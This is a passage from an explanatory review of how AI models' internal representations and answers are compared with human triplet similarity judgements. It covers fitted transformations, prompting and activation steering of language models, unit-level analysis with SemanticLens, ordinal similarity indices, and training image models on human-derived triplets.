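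Most of the ten networks added for the larger test had learned to match images with text. With all 30 networks, even the type of network was hard to identify. The best predictor had the same type of training as the source (supervised, unsupervised or image–text) in 73.7 per cent of runs. It had the same architecture in 70.3 per cent, although there were only two architectures.

This is partly because W can undo the differences between networks. In the earlier example, dividing the formality unit's value by ten turns the second network's space into the first's. If two networks contain the same information in different proportions, both can predict the answers almost equally well, and which one ranks first can depend on noise.

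But the errors were also systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, ranked first too often when another network had produced the answers. Four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second, on average, at predicting their own answers. Differences in the number of adjustable weights don't explain this, because reducing every network to 500 features did not improve recovery.

Avitan and Golan then looked for properties that predicted how far the true source would be ahead of each rival. They found three:

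- The lead was smaller if W had changed the source's similarities a lot in the first step. Such a network's answers presumably owe more to the human data behind W than to the network itself.
- The lead was larger if the rival needed a big change to fit human data, since such rivals predicted other networks' answers less well.
- The lead was smaller if the source had a high *effective dimensionality* after the transformation. This is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes. Four axes with equal variance give 4, while variances of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06.

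These are associations within one set of networks, so they don't prove what caused the errors.

The researchers compared unchanged activations, one weight per feature, a W with ten columns and a full W. Restricting W made the source easier to identify but lowered accuracy on the human choices. With a full W, several networks came close to the noise ceiling on those choices, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher who chose the method by accuracy alone would therefore use the full W, where high accuracy is the weakest evidence of a shared representation.

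Avitan and Golan suggest choosing items on which the candidate networks disagree. For AI replies, this could mean asking raters mostly about triplets that two model spaces order differently, because answers to the other triplets can't favour either space.

### Asking the model

A language model can also answer triplet questions itself. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 models 35,000 triplet questions about 128 THINGS objects, named in words such as "lion" and "banjo". They used the crowd kernel's loss to fit a 30-dimensional map to 28,000 of each model's answers, and held back the other fifth. Those 28,000 answers are slightly more than dn log₂ n, but only about half of the number given by the more cautious rule of thumb. They then shifted, rotated and rescaled each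 model's map and measured how much of the variation in the human THINGS map it explained.

One reason to study a model's answers instead of its activations is that there is no general way to tell which part of a language model holds human-like knowledge of concepts. Giving people and models nearly the same task also makes the comparison fairer. But the resulting map describes how a model answers, which depends on more than how it arranges concepts internally.

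Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a match with the human map. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that this tuning brings a model's representations closer to people's. But tuned models may only be better at answering the question, while their internal representations stay much the same. The match also correlated at 0.68 with scores on a test of following instructions. Maps built from answers can't separate these explanations, but comparing activations from before and after tuning might.

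General ability doesn't guarantee that a model will match the human map either. GPT-5.4 matched it less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, a much smaller model that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, did notably well.

A second study, *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), shows how much the map depends on the prompt. It used 46 round objects, 25 artefacts and 21 fruits or vegetables, with sizes balanced across the two groups. People judged the objects either by kind or by size. Three language models answered 2,500 triplet questions under each of three prompts, which asked about kind, size or just similarity. The table shows how strongly the models' two-dimensional maps correlated with the human ones.

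| Model | Neutral prompt, human kind map | Neutral prompt, human size map | Kind prompt, human kind map | Size prompt, human size map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

Under the neutral prompt, all three models leaned towards judging by kind. Asking Qwen about size produced a map that resembled the human size map less than Qwen's neutral-prompt map did. A model's weights are the same under every prompt, but its answers can change, so a map of those answers depends on both the model and the prompt.

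The researchers also tried to change the judgements by altering the model's activations directly. One method adds the average difference between activations for two sets of prompts, which should push the model towards judging by kind or size without mentioning either. These methods produced fewer correct answers than simply asking the model to judge by kind or size. A direction in the activations that distinguishes two tasks may therefore have little effect on the answers. Interventions like these are still a good way to connect a model's answers with its activations, because the researcher changes the activations and observes what happens to the answers.

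### Judging what single units respond to

Human judgements reveal more about a model's internals if the items people compare are selected using the model's activations. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collected the image patches that most strongly activate each unit of an image network. A second AI model turned each unit's patches into a list of numbers, and a program used these lists to calculate how similar two units are and how clear each unit's theme is.

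More than 218 crowdworkers judged the same patches, and their judgements had correlations above 0.74 with the calculated measures. In one task, workers saw the patches for three units and looked for the odd one out. The calculated measures often did better than the workers, perhaps because people on Mechanical Turk tend to hurry.

An ordinal embedding of such judgements would map units instead of outputs. Its distances would still reflect how similar the raters found the units, which might not match the units' roles in the network. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a zebra's stripes and a fish's stripes look alike, but a network that tells the two animals apart may use them very differently. A network can also connect things that look different. In one network, a unit that responds to people with dark skin contributed to recognising steel drums, and similarity judgements would probably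 miss that connection.

The table compares these approaches with ordinary judgements of outputs.

| Source of the triplets | Example | What the distances describe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People compare outputs or other items | 4.7 million THINGS choices | How raters judge the items |
| A program compares activations | 20 million choices for VGG-16 | One layer, under one measure of similarity |
| The model answers questions | 35,000 answers from each of 77 models | How the model answers under one prompt |
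| People compare examples for single units | Over 218 crowdworkers | How raters judge what the units respond to |

### Comparing the order of distances

If activations are available for the items people judged, a researcher can compare the two spaces without fitting a W. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) defines the *triplet similarity index* as the share of triplets that have the same ordering in both spaces. The *quadruplet similarity index* is the same share for comparisons between pairs with no item in common. Both indices equal 1 if the spaces agree completely and average about 0.5 if they are unrelated, whatever the number of items or dimensions.

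The two indices can differ sharply. In an earlier example, two businesslike messages lay at 0 and 1 on a line and two limericks at 10 and 11. Moving the last limerick from 11 to 14 changes no triplet comparison, so the triplet index stays at 1. The quadruplet index drops to one third, because two of the three comparisons between separate pairs were ties before the move but not after it. Soares and colleagues give an equivalent example.

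A random sample of 18,445 triplets is enough to estimate the index to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, whether the collection has a hundred items or a million.

Soares and colleagues use the index to compare AI models' spaces with one another, but a researcher could also use it to compare activations with a map fitted to human answers. Checking the activations directly against the answers would avoid any errors in the map, although disagreement between raters would then limit the score. With free-form replies, the researcher also has to choose a layer and decide whether to record activations while the model writes the reply or after it has read the finished text.

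An index well above 0.5 can come from a single obvious distinction. Suppose half the replies are letters and half are limericks, and both spaces keep the two groups far apart but are otherwise unrelated. In half of all triplets, one candidate belongs to the anchor's group and the other doesn't, and the spaces always agree on these. They agree on about half of the rest, so the index is about 0.75. It therefore makes sense to also calculate the index within each group.

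A low score is also hard to interpret. The two networks that write identical replies agree on only eight of twelve triplets, so if the raters' space matched the first network exactly, the second would have an index of only 0.67. The index avoids the flexibility of W, but it depends on how strongly each unit varies, which W can correct for.

### Training on human triplets

Some researchers train models to agree with human similarity judgements, as with DreamSim in the previous section. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) fitted a transformation of a large image model to the THINGS choices. The transformed model predicted 61.7 per cent of the test choices, against a ceiling of 66.7 per cent. They then used it to label triplets from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained several other image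 models on these labels.

They tested the models on new odd-one-out judgements at three levels of difference:

| Photographs in the triplet | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Agreement among people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| From the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| On either side of a category boundary | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

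Models can score higher than the agreement among people because the correct answer is the one that most people gave.

The match after training is real and has practical benefits. For example, the trained models were better at classifying images from one example per class in 32 of 40 tests. But the match isn't evidence about the original models. Before training, one of them got 36 per cent of the broad comparisons right, barely more than guessing, and its activations placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with a similar colour, texture or background. After training, it got 66 per cent right and placed lizards close to other animals.

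The trained models' accuracy is also weak evidence of what each one was like before training. Their scores on the broad comparisons were spread over 21 percentage points before training and only 3 afterwards, and their internal similarities, which had differed considerably, became much more alike. In the 2026 study by Mahner and colleagues, the same kind of training gave eight of nine models more widely shared dimensions. Finding out whether a model already arranged things as people do requires testing its activations from before the training.

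Fitting W is a milder version of the same procedure. It leaves the network unchanged, but W depends on the human answers, so the predictions depend on both the network and those answers.

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* also trains models to give a reason for each choice. For each human choice, the researchers removed the 66 SPoSE dimensions one at a time to find which one most affected the predicted probability of that choice. A language model then wrote an explanation based on that dimension, and versions of Qwen3-VL learned to produce the explanation before choosing. Models of three sizes matched 56.2 to 57.0 per cent of 453,642 new human choices.

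The explanations come from a statistical model of human answers and a program that put its dimensions into words. An AI model could learn to write them without using them to make its choices, even though they sound like a description of how it decides. One way to check would be to replace the stated reason with a different one and see whether the model's choice changes.
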